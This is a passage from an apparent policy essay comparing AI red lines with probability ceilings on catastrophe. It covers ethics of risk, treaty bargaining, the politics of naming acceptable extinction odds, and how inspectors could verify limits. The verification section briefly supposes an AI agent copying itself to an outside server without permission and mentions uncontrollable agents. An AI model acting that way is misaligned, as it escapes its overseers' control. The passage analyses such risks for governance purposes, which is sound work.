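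He also thought that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as a person with epilepsy who is barred from driving and has to take taxis. By the same reasoning, countries that use a treaty to stop a poor country from building advanced AI might owe that country compensation.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a criterion based on reciprocity, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this standard, because most people endangered by other drivers also benefit from the roads. The standard is harder to meet when a few companies create a danger for everybody. A farmer in a country with no AI industry would face the same chance of extinction as the companies' shareholders, but might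 gain very little if things went well.

A fair procedure doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable. The soldier's computer gives every city an equal chance of survival, but that doesn't make destroying one acceptable. A vote is better than a lottery because people can consider the reasons for taking the risk, but a majority that accepts a risk of extinction imposes it on everyone who voted against it. Requiring unanimity would protect the dissenters but give every person on Earth a veto over almost everything. Fair procedures are a stronger justification when the risk is small, the people exposed to it benefit, and doing nothing is also dangerous.

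### What this means for a treaty

Suppose a treaty would ban the release of a certain kind of AI system. Each release would do a lot of good, but would also have an independent 0.9 in 1,000 chance of leading to a pandemic that kills a million random people. Companies plan 1,000 releases over the coming decades.

The rule against any chance of harm supports the ban, but it would also prohibit most research on dangerous viruses and probably air travel. The rule that applies only when harm is certain does not support the ban. The doctrine of double effect does not support it either, at least as an absolute prohibition, because the developers don't intend to cause a pandemic, even if a terrorist who uses their system does.

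With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, each release is acceptable by itself, but if the threshold applies to the whole sequence, the companies must stop after one. Tarsney's approach judges each choice separately, but a government deciding whether to sign the treaty makes one choice about all the releases, much like the person with the single button. Allowing them carries a 59 percent chance of at least one pandemic, which is above even Tarsney's lax threshold of 50 percent.

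The government could object that it wouldn't itself be violating the prohibition. Absolute duties mainly restrict what an agent does itself and don't usually require it to minimise violations by others. They therefore give a developer a clearer reason not to release a dangerous system than they give a state to stop developers elsewhere. To justify the treaty, the state would also need a duty to protect people.

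The approach based on individual objections gives very different results depending on how many people a catastrophe would kill. A million deaths among 8 billion people is 1 in 8,000, so even all 1,000 releases together expose each person to only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of death. That is below the threshold, so the approach would not ban them, although the expected number of deaths is 900,000. If the catastrophe were extinction, each release would expose everyone to the full 0.9 in 1,000 risk, and the second release would put everyone over the threshold. Huemer grants that repeated risks to the same person are relatively rare in ordinary life. Repeated risks of extinction, however, always threaten the same people.

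Under Huemer's finite weights, the parties should ban the releases if the expected harm outweighs the benefits, with an exception for any release that would do enough good. Under lexical priority, the benefits are almost irrelevant. If the prohibited act is causing a pandemic, the parties should sign the ban if it would reduce the expected number of pandemics at all, and refuse if it would increase that number, for example by pushing the work into secret laboratories.

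On most of these views, the case for a ban depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The text of the ban doesn't have to mention probability, since governments can consider it while they negotiate and then write an absolute prohibition. But if they defend the ban by saying that some things are wrong however unlikely the harm, they rely on either the rule that forbids almost everything or the one under which benefits almost never count.

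Deciding which acts to group together is easier for treaty drafters than for moral philosophers. A philosopher needs a reason why some acts belong together and others don't, and nobody in this debate has found one that works in every case. Negotiators only need a convention that the parties will accept, such as counting together all releases in a calendar year. That cutoff is morally arbitrary, but tax authorities already use it without much trouble.

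## Which form governments can agree on

Governments can agree on a rule that has no philosophical justification, as long as each of them prefers it to having no rule. They can probably find such a rule more easily with red lines than with a probability ceiling, because they can negotiate prohibitions one at a time. If two rivals both reject letting AI launch nuclear weapons but disagree about self-improving systems, they can ban the first and keep arguing about the second. They can't adopt a ceiling in parts like this, because even after they define the catastrophe and the period, they have no agreement until they settle the maximum probability.

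### Haggling over a number

The ceiling that a government prefers depends on what it gains from risky AI, how much it would lose in a catastrophe, and how likely it thinks one is. Suppose that doubling the ceiling would let a country's companies earn an extra $1 billion a year, and that a catastrophe would cost the country $10 trillion. If the world uses the whole allowance, doubling a ceiling of *p* adds *p* to the yearly risk, which costs the country *p* × $10 trillion in expected losses. The country therefore gains from doubling any ceiling stricter than $1 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 1 in 10,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

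| Country | Yearly gain from doubling the ceiling | Loss in a catastrophe | Wants to loosen any ceiling stricter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI industry | $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very small AI industry | $10 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 1 million |
| Large AI industry, less exposed to the catastrophe | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large AI industry, thinks official risk estimates are ten times too low | $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

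These countries disagree by a factor of up to 1,000, even though they define catastrophe the same way and use the same reasoning. Their exposure would differ less if the catastrophe were extinction, but their gains and estimates would still vary. Each government also has a reason to exaggerate its gains, since it can then demand more for giving them up.

Many governments couldn't check estimates of AI risk themselves. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, presented figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A government without such experts can decide for itself whether it objects to AI launching missiles, but it would have to take other countries' word for whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

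### Why "never" attracts agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. People choose it because it stands out and they expect others to choose it for the same reason. He argued that focal points also matter when people can talk, since each side in a negotiation has to guess where the other will stop making concessions.

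One of his examples was poison gas. Armies could have adopted a rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but there are many such rules and no obvious reason to pick one over the others. "No gas" is simple, and each side can expect the other to think of it. It is also easier to maintain, because if an army uses a little gas, its enemy can't tell how much more will follow.

Zero also has the advantage over other numbers that it is the same in any units, so a limit of zero per year is also zero per century. But nobody can keep the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero, so "never" works better for rules about what people do, such as the ban on giving AI launch authority.

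Round numbers can be focal points too. Schelling gave the example of a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63, which invites the customer to bargain him down to $2,500. Governments have chosen round numbers from continuous scales. The United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C.

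For risk, however, there are too many round numbers to choose from. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is no rounder than 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Using round numbers might stop negotiators from haggling over 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000, but that is the least important part of the dispute. Precedents could narrow the choice, but they conflict. Countries can cite the 1 in a million from the UK's nuclear rules to argue for a strict limit, or the American figure of 1 in 10,000 for core damage to argue for a loose one.

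### The lowest common denominator

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Its best evidence is that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary made the same point.

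This shows that rivals can agree to rule something out without agreeing on a probability. But they probably gave up little, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The campaign's version would require them to give up more, because it also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which could include deciding whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. The organisers describe their version as a principle the two countries have already agreed to, but the Lima statement is narrower.

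The six areas of risk that came up at all of the organisers' workshops are weaker evidence. The organisers report that representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part, but they don't list anyone from the American, Chinese or Russian governments, whose agreement would be the hardest to get.

One of the six workshops was held in London in December 2025, as part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society sorted the workshop's results into seven areas, which cover the campaign's six and add human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure. It also warned that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". For instance, some participants wanted to bar children from powerful AI systems, while others thought a broad ban could violate children's freedom of expression. They also disagreed about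 evidence, with several arguing that regulators might never act against manipulation if they waited for the quantifiable proof of harm that companies ask for.

The participants were mostly experts who could speak freely, because nobody was allowed to attribute their remarks. Diplomats instructed by rival governments would presumably find it harder to agree. The participants thought the United States and China would have to coordinate before there could be any universal red line on loss of control, and expected governments to claim exemptions for national security.

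Talks between those two countries in September 2026 offer better evidence of what governments can agree on. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for twelve hours. Afterwards, Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for critical threats, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The threats included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. These fall into three of the campaign's six areas. However, keeping weapons away from terrorists and criminals restricts other people more than it restricts either government.

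### Vague wording

Governments can also reach agreement by leaving the difficult part undefined. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second rule is narrower, since most military decisions aren't major.

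The understanding isn't in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only approve the whole operation at the start.

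The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, but what it forbids is much less clear. It may still be useful, because diplomats can try to define "major" later, and either government can complain if the other openly lets machines start a battle. But the dispute about how much autonomy to allow remains unresolved.

A ceiling can also postpone a dispute. A government that considers an AI catastrophe practically impossible might sign a limit of 1 in a million a year because it expects the risk to stay far below that. Its disagreement with more worried governments would return as soon as the assessors published their first estimate.

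### The autonomous weapons talks

Talks on autonomous weapons are a longer test of whether governments will agree to categorical demands. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

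States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A review conference in 2021 failed to produce binding limits and sent the issue back to a group of experts (Stern, *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). By the next review conference, in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

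More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year. Russia led the resistance. The United States held back from a binding treaty, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China expressed support for a new protocol or at least openness to one. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports these positions, relaying the Guardian. Negotiators argued for hours over a few words on the last night and finished after four in the morning, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but its legal status is still undecided.

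The same Ukrainian report says that in September, American and Russian delegates removed from a UN draft the requirement that a person verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. Two months after rejecting this fairly precise rule, the US government announced a vague one about human involvement as an achievement.

The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any of them can block a decision. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, warns that any deal is therefore likely to reflect "the lowest common denominator". The red-lines campaign uses the same phrase to promote its proposal. In Geneva, the parties agreed only to two more years of talks.

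A numerical limit would probably not have done better. The countries that resisted want to keep developing these weapons, so they would have had the same reason to resist a cap on, for example, the probability that a drone attacks a civilian. The categorical form alone cannot explain the failure either, because the same convention adopted a categorical ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any major army depended on them. The form of a limit seems to matter less than how much the most powerful countries would have to give up.

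Supporters of a ban could avoid the consensus rule by going through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed negotiations. Willing states could also write their own treaty, as others did for landmines. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among countries that don't join, but it would be much less useful against self-improving AI, because without the United States and China it would not bind most of the leading developers.

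### The end-2026 deadline

The *Global Call* organisers suggested that governments endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance produce a clear set in Geneva in July. Negotiations would then open by the end of the year.

As of early December, this doesn't seem to have happened. The organisers' account of their progress, updated after the Delhi summit, mentions a workshop they held there but no government endorsement of red lines. The Geneva dialogue did widen participation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in discussions on AI governance before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The General Assembly result closest to what the campaign wanted is the committee vote on autonomous weapons, which covers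 only one of the campaign's six areas.

The United States and China agreed mostly to share information. At their Washington summit in September, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). These measures could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but they don't prohibit anything. Trump told reporters after the summit that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

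On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). At the end of the summit, he called on them only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

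The proposed framework would include coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. It is also neither a list of prohibitions nor a ceiling. Guterres wanted countries to use common terminology and make their risk assessments comparable, without adopting a single model of regulation (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Common terms and comparable assessments could later help with either form, because countries that measure risk differently can't agree on whether the world is under a ceiling and may not agree on whether a particular system is over a red line.

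Governments that gain little from a limit might still accept it to keep their access to foreign markets. In Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles.

### The case for a number

The *Global Call* organisers cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a precedent for red lines. But the original agreement of 1987 set numerical limits, requiring countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990, with stronger evidence of the damage and better substitutes, the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000. Many governments that accepted a 50 percent cut in 1987 would probably have refused a ban.

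A probability ceiling could tighten in the same way, for example by starting at 1 in 1,000 a year and falling tenfold every decade. But the starting level is hard to set. If the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues are roughly right, the risk would already be far above 1 in 1,000, and governments would be reluctant to endorse a ceiling high enough to meet.

Numbers also make compromise easier. If one country wants 1 in 1,000 and another wants 1 in 100,000, they can settle on 1 in 10,000, perhaps with access to advanced chips as compensation for whichever gives up more. They could still disagree about what counts as halfway, because the ordinary average of the two proposals is about 1 in 2,000, five times looser than 1 in 10,000.

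Red lines also allow some trading. A government might accept a ban on self-replicating systems in return for a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments can also make a partial concession by adding "major" or "meaningful" to a prohibition, but then neither side knows how much it has given away.

Finally, a ceiling can adapt to new evidence without new negotiations. If researchers find that a type of system is safer than people feared, assessors can lower their risk estimates, and the ceiling will permit more of it. A red line against that type of system would stay in force until the parties amended it, and under a consensus rule a single country could block the amendment. But the parties might also want to revise the ceiling itself, and a limit that has moved once is less of a focal point. After relaxing it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, they would find it harder to argue against 1 in 2,000.

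All of these advantages require the parties to know roughly where they are on the scale. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could count tonnes of chemicals. If governments can't tell whether the yearly risk from AI is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, a promise to reduce it tenfold is no clearer than a promise of "meaningful human control".

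## The political cost of naming an acceptable chance of extinction

Even if governments could measure the risk from AI precisely, a head of government who signs a ceiling on the probability of extinction would have to tell voters how large a chance of everyone dying she will allow. Voters might punish her for this even if the ceiling makes them much safer.

### Lives against money

A *taboo trade-off* is an exchange of something people hold sacred, such as a human life, for something ordinary, such as money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studied how people judge someone who considers one. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director who can save Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needs a liver transplant. In half of the versions, the transplant would cost $1 million that Robert could otherwise spend on hospital needs such as equipment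 and doctors' salaries. In the other half, he has only one liver for two dying boys. The psychologists call this a *tragic trade-off*, because both sides are sacred.

The versions also differed in what Robert chose, and in whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time. Each participant read one version. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

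| What Robert chose | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| The $1 million over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People were angriest when Robert let Johnny die to save money. But they also thought worse of him if he saved Johnny after long thought than if he did so at once. When people separately rated how much he deserved punishment, such as losing his job, saving Johnny after long thought scored 3.13, almost as much as quickly letting him die (3.35). When Robert had to choose between two boys, people preferred him to take his time.

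Negotiations over a ceiling could take years, as officials argue over whether to allow 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. A long debate will probably make voters angrier if they think their government is weighing lives against AI companies' profits, but it may look responsible if they think it is weighing some lives against others, such as those of patients who need AI-designed medicines. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the Robert who decided slowly also found the decision difficult. A government that spent years on technical details might not cause much outrage if it obviously wanted the lowest achievable risk.

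*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. *Attending to Moral Values* (Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues) describes an example in which Tetlock told people who firmly opposed a market in human organs that it would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor patients would get financial help, and that nobody would have to sell an organ out of poverty. 40 percent of them changed their minds. But these conditions improve the proposal as well as its description, so the result doesn't show that a leader can remove a taboo by choosing better words.

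Leaders' own resistance can also weaken. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that a taboo against a weapon may stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm. His example is General George Marshall, who proposed using chemical weapons in 1945, when the United States expected heavy casualties in the war against Japan. Pelopidas and Renic argue in *The Tragedy Trap* that presenting choices as tragic has helped people who make decisions about nuclear weapons and armed drones escape accountability. A leader could similarly claim that rival countries forced her to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, even if she had never pushed for a lower number.

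Explaining the compromise honestly may not help a leader either. *Tetlock and Taboo*, the economist Bryan Caplan's summary of this research, describes a study in which students judged politicians' arguments about abortion. Some denied that there was any trade-off, some admitted one, and others explained in philosophical detail why both sides had a point. The more complex a politician's explanation, the less their own side trusted them, and the other side gave them little credit for it. Only deeply ambivalent people preferred the complex version. A leader who explains why 1 in 10,000 is a sensible compromise could therefore lose supporters who want zero without winning over people who want no limit. This matters less if most voters haven't made up their minds about AI.

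### Companies that did the calculation

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to passengers who were severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis, which had compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design. A judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

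Viscusi tested whether a company's risk analysis makes juries harsher. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a car accident, in scenarios that varied whether the manufacturer had carried out a risk analysis and what kind. They awarded punitive damages more often if the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. They also imposed a larger penalty if the company had put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, even though a higher value justifies spending more on safety.

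Viscusi's explanation is that jurors used the company's figure as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. For example, damages of $3 million may look too small to punish a company whose memo valued a life at $5 million, but severe if the memo's figure was $200,000.

These results give companies an incentive not to put a value on a life. A manufacturer that never does so still has to decide whether to install a safer fuel tank, but it leaves no document for a lawyer to read to the jury. Governments have a similar reason to avoid probability ceilings, because a minister who signs a promise to keep risks "adequately mitigated" can later say she never accepted any deaths.

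The comparison isn't exact, because a cost-benefit analysis also proves that the company knew about the danger and sold the car anyway. Jurors may have punished the company for that rather than for the calculation itself. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the jurors' response unsurprising after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, in which a cost-benefit analysis led Ford to reject an $11 safety change. Unlike Ford, a government that signs a ceiling may be reducing a danger that other people created.

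Viscusi found in a later article, *Punitive Damages*, that awards also varied with how the company presented its analysis at trial. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he found that state judges were less likely than jurors to expect zero risk, which suggests that experience with such decisions helps. But the jurors' errors were particularly large for unlikely accidents with very large losses, and a ceiling on the probability of extinction concerns the most extreme case of that kind.

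### Eighty deaths a year

An opponent of the treaty wouldn't need to argue about whether 1 in 100 million is a small number. She could multiply it by the world's population of about 8 billion:

| Ceiling on extinction, per year | Expected deaths per year, worldwide | Expected deaths per year, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 340 |
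| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 34,000 |

Opponents could restate even Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million as "eighty deaths a year". If the limit were 1 in 10,000, an American opponent could say the president has agreed to let AI kill almost as many Americans each year as car accidents do.

The multiplication is correct, but this description of it is misleading. The 800,000 expected deaths are an average over everything that might happen, and extinction would not kill that number of people in any actual year. Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, there is at most a 0.01 percent chance in any given year that AI kills everyone, and otherwise there are no deaths from extinction.

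The president could use the same arithmetic in her defence. If the annual risk was 1 in 1,000 before the treaty, the ceiling reduces expected deaths from 8 million a year to 800,000, saving an average of 7.2 million lives a year. But she would have to tell voters that they currently face a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, and her opponent could easily find an expert who disputes it. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

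Converting a probability into deaths also makes it harder to ignore. Baron and Leshner found that people were less likely to insist on a value they called absolute when the violation was small or improbable. Many voters might therefore accept a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction. Describing the same risk as "eighty deaths" makes them less likely to accept it, because the deaths sound certain. The experiment with Johnny, who will definitely die without a transplant, is probably a better guide to how people react to the eighty deaths than to how they react to the probability.

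AI executives mention much larger numbers in public. Elon Musk, for instance, has put the chance of doom at around 20 percent. His estimate can serve as a warning, but a leader who signed a 20 percent ceiling would cause a scandal, because they would be permitting that risk.

Even a forecast can cause outrage if it seems to let someone profit from deaths. In 2003, critics accused the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon-funded project to forecast events in the Middle East, of letting people bet on terrorist killings. The Pentagon quickly cancelled it. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on the project, writes in *Automatic Norms* that Tetlock's result about slow decisions helped him understand the reaction.

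### Leaving out the word

The *Global Call* warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of human control, but it doesn't contain the word "extinction". The organisers say they left it out after long hesitation, because most of the heads of state and organisations wouldn't have signed otherwise. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. They thought this loss would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and early feedback suggested that policymakers and the public would find it more concrete. Some supporters of the appeal were disappointed.

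Leaving the word out allowed the organisers to build a broader coalition of people who expect AI to kill everybody and people who mainly worry about how chatbots affect children. Parties to a probability ceiling would have to resolve such differences, because they have to define the catastrophe. If public figures avoid the word when calling for disasters to be prevented, they will presumably be even less willing to use it when stating a permitted probability.

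However, they may have avoided it because it sounds like science fiction, not because it is taboo. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The team, which included campaign and communications professionals, wanted to know what would mobilise the public, and a message that fails to do that might still be acceptable in a treaty.

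Some people have been willing to use the word "extinction" publicly. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and AI executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Warnings about extinction became more common in mainstream news in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic discussed the danger publicly. Politicians who avoided the word in 2025 might be more comfortable with it now.

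Drafters could avoid naming an acceptable chance of extinction by defining the catastrophe as, say, a million deaths. This would make the ceiling easier to accept, but the signatories would still be permitting some chance of a million deaths. Red lines avoid that problem, and their absolute wording may also help a campaign to grow. *The Cost of Conviction*, a 2026 conference abstract by the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, describes studies in which presenting an issue in terms of sacred values made people more willing to act but less willing to compromise. That unwillingness to compromise is a disadvantage once negotiations begin.

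### What the public says it would accept

If voters would accept some number, signing it might do a leader less political harm than she fears. The best available evidence is a survey of 933 Australians, summarised in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), in which 94 percent said they expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel gives the risk of death in aviation as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year.

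There is no obvious way to turn this into a ceiling, because nothing about AI corresponds to a flight. One could compare yearly deaths instead. If expected deaths from AI extinction may not exceed deaths from aviation, the ceiling is 150 deaths divided by 8 billion people, or about 1 in 53 million a year. This is close to Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million. But the respondents didn't choose that number, and probably few of them knew how safe aviation is. They may only have meant that AI should be very safe.

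Respondents' other answers suggest a much higher tolerance for risk. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which is still 1 in 200. Half wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the other half would, then at least 44 percent of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a 1 percent risk of catastrophe (94 + 50 − 100 = 44).

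These people aren't necessarily confused. The aviation question was about a standard, with no benefit from lowering it, while the other question included enormous benefits. Those benefits were longer lives and a safer climate rather than money, so the trade looks more tragic than taboo. A government could cite either answer as public support for a ceiling, but the two ceilings would differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

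Survey respondents could also demand safety without giving up a cheaper medical diagnosis or a job at a data centre, and Australians may not be typical of voters in countries with large AI industries. But when respondents had to choose, 74 percent worried that their government would regulate AI too little, and only 26 percent that it would regulate too much. That result should encourage a leader who is considering any kind of limit.

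### The case for publishing the number

Refusing to name an acceptable risk doesn't reduce the risk. In the invented example of a regulator whose tests miss one dangerous system in ten, the approvals in one year carried about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe was extinction, that is 8 million expected deaths, ten times as many as under the 1 in 10,000 ceiling that looked hard to defend. But because the number didn't appear in any document, nobody could campaign against it, and a country that shared the danger but had no AI industry couldn't ask why the limit was so high.

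Governments publish numbers about death in other fields. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued each life saved by a rule at $6.1 million, according to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*. Dutch flood policy aims to ensure that by 2050 everyone who lives behind a dike has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of drowning each year. British nuclear regulators also publish limits on the risk of death.

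Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two critics of cost-benefit analysis, object that any price for a life is arbitrary or offensive. They could attack the agency's figure only because the agency had published it, which is one advantage of publication. The economist Smith, in *Choice Cuts*, replies that every public decision involves trade-offs whether or not anyone states them. He is right, but that doesn't make any particular number a good one, and an agency can use a badly chosen number to make a political decision look scientific.

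These precedents are weaker for extinction. After a flood, most of the country is still alive to rebuild the dikes and sue the government, and engineers have long records of water levels. Specialists also usually set these numbers in technical documents, so a prime minister rarely has to defend them in public. Negotiators could likewise put a ceiling on extinction risk in a technical annex, but the annex would still be public, and an opponent who found a "maximum probability of human extinction" in it would probably publicize it.

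The title of *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers* suggests that openness might still win more trust than politicians expect. The paper also points out that people tend to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, and that policies based on this preference can make things worse. A leader who signs a treaty permitting a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction has to explain that number. Voters may be angrier at her than at a leader who signs nothing and leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000, even though the treaty makes them ten times safer.

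## What inspectors could verify

A leader who signs either kind of limit will want to know whether other countries are keeping to it. How much inspectors can tell her depends on whether the limit applies to an act, an AI system's capabilities or tendencies, or a probability.

### Acts, abilities and estimates

Acts leave evidence that inspectors can look for, such as the order that gave an AI system launch authority or the electricity that a training run consumed. Inspectors can't observe an ability or a tendency directly, so they have to test the system and infer the rest. For a probability of catastrophe, they can only examine how someone arrived at the estimate.

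| Limit | What inspectors must establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use red line, such as no AI launch authority | What people did | Orders, procedures, interviews |
| Ban on training runs above a certain size | What people did | Chips, power use, training records |
| Behaviour red line, such as no system that can copy itself | What a system can do or tends to do | Tests, records of use |
| Probability ceiling | Whether an estimate is sound | Risk models, their inputs, the assessors |

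Red lines on military use may be among the hardest to verify, though they are among the easiest to define. Even if an act leaves clear traces, foreign inspectors may never get to see them. A nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival's officials read its launch procedures, and the AI software could run on a few computers in a bunker.

### What clean tests can show

If an AI agent copies itself to an outside server without permission during an inspection, it has crossed a red line against self-replication. But an agent that passes a thousand tests may still cross that line in the next one.

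If an agent crosses the line with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* tests are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Inspectors who see *n* clean tests can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* for which this chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

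| Clean tests | Highest crossing rate that inspectors can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

Three million tests may be practical if computers can run and grade them. If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies of the agent could finish them in under two weeks. But testing whether a system helps novices make a pathogen requires human participants, and recruiting three million novices is impractical.

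A rate of one in a million tasks may also be too high. If people gave the agent a billion tasks a day, it could cross the line 1,000 times a day.

A test can prove that a model has crossed a red line only if it reproduces the forbidden behaviour itself, and many tests measure something easier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes an argument by a researcher named Righetti about tests that use biology questions. A model that does badly on them probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but a model that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a non-expert through laboratory work. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help, and designing practical tests from there.

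### When the model notices the test

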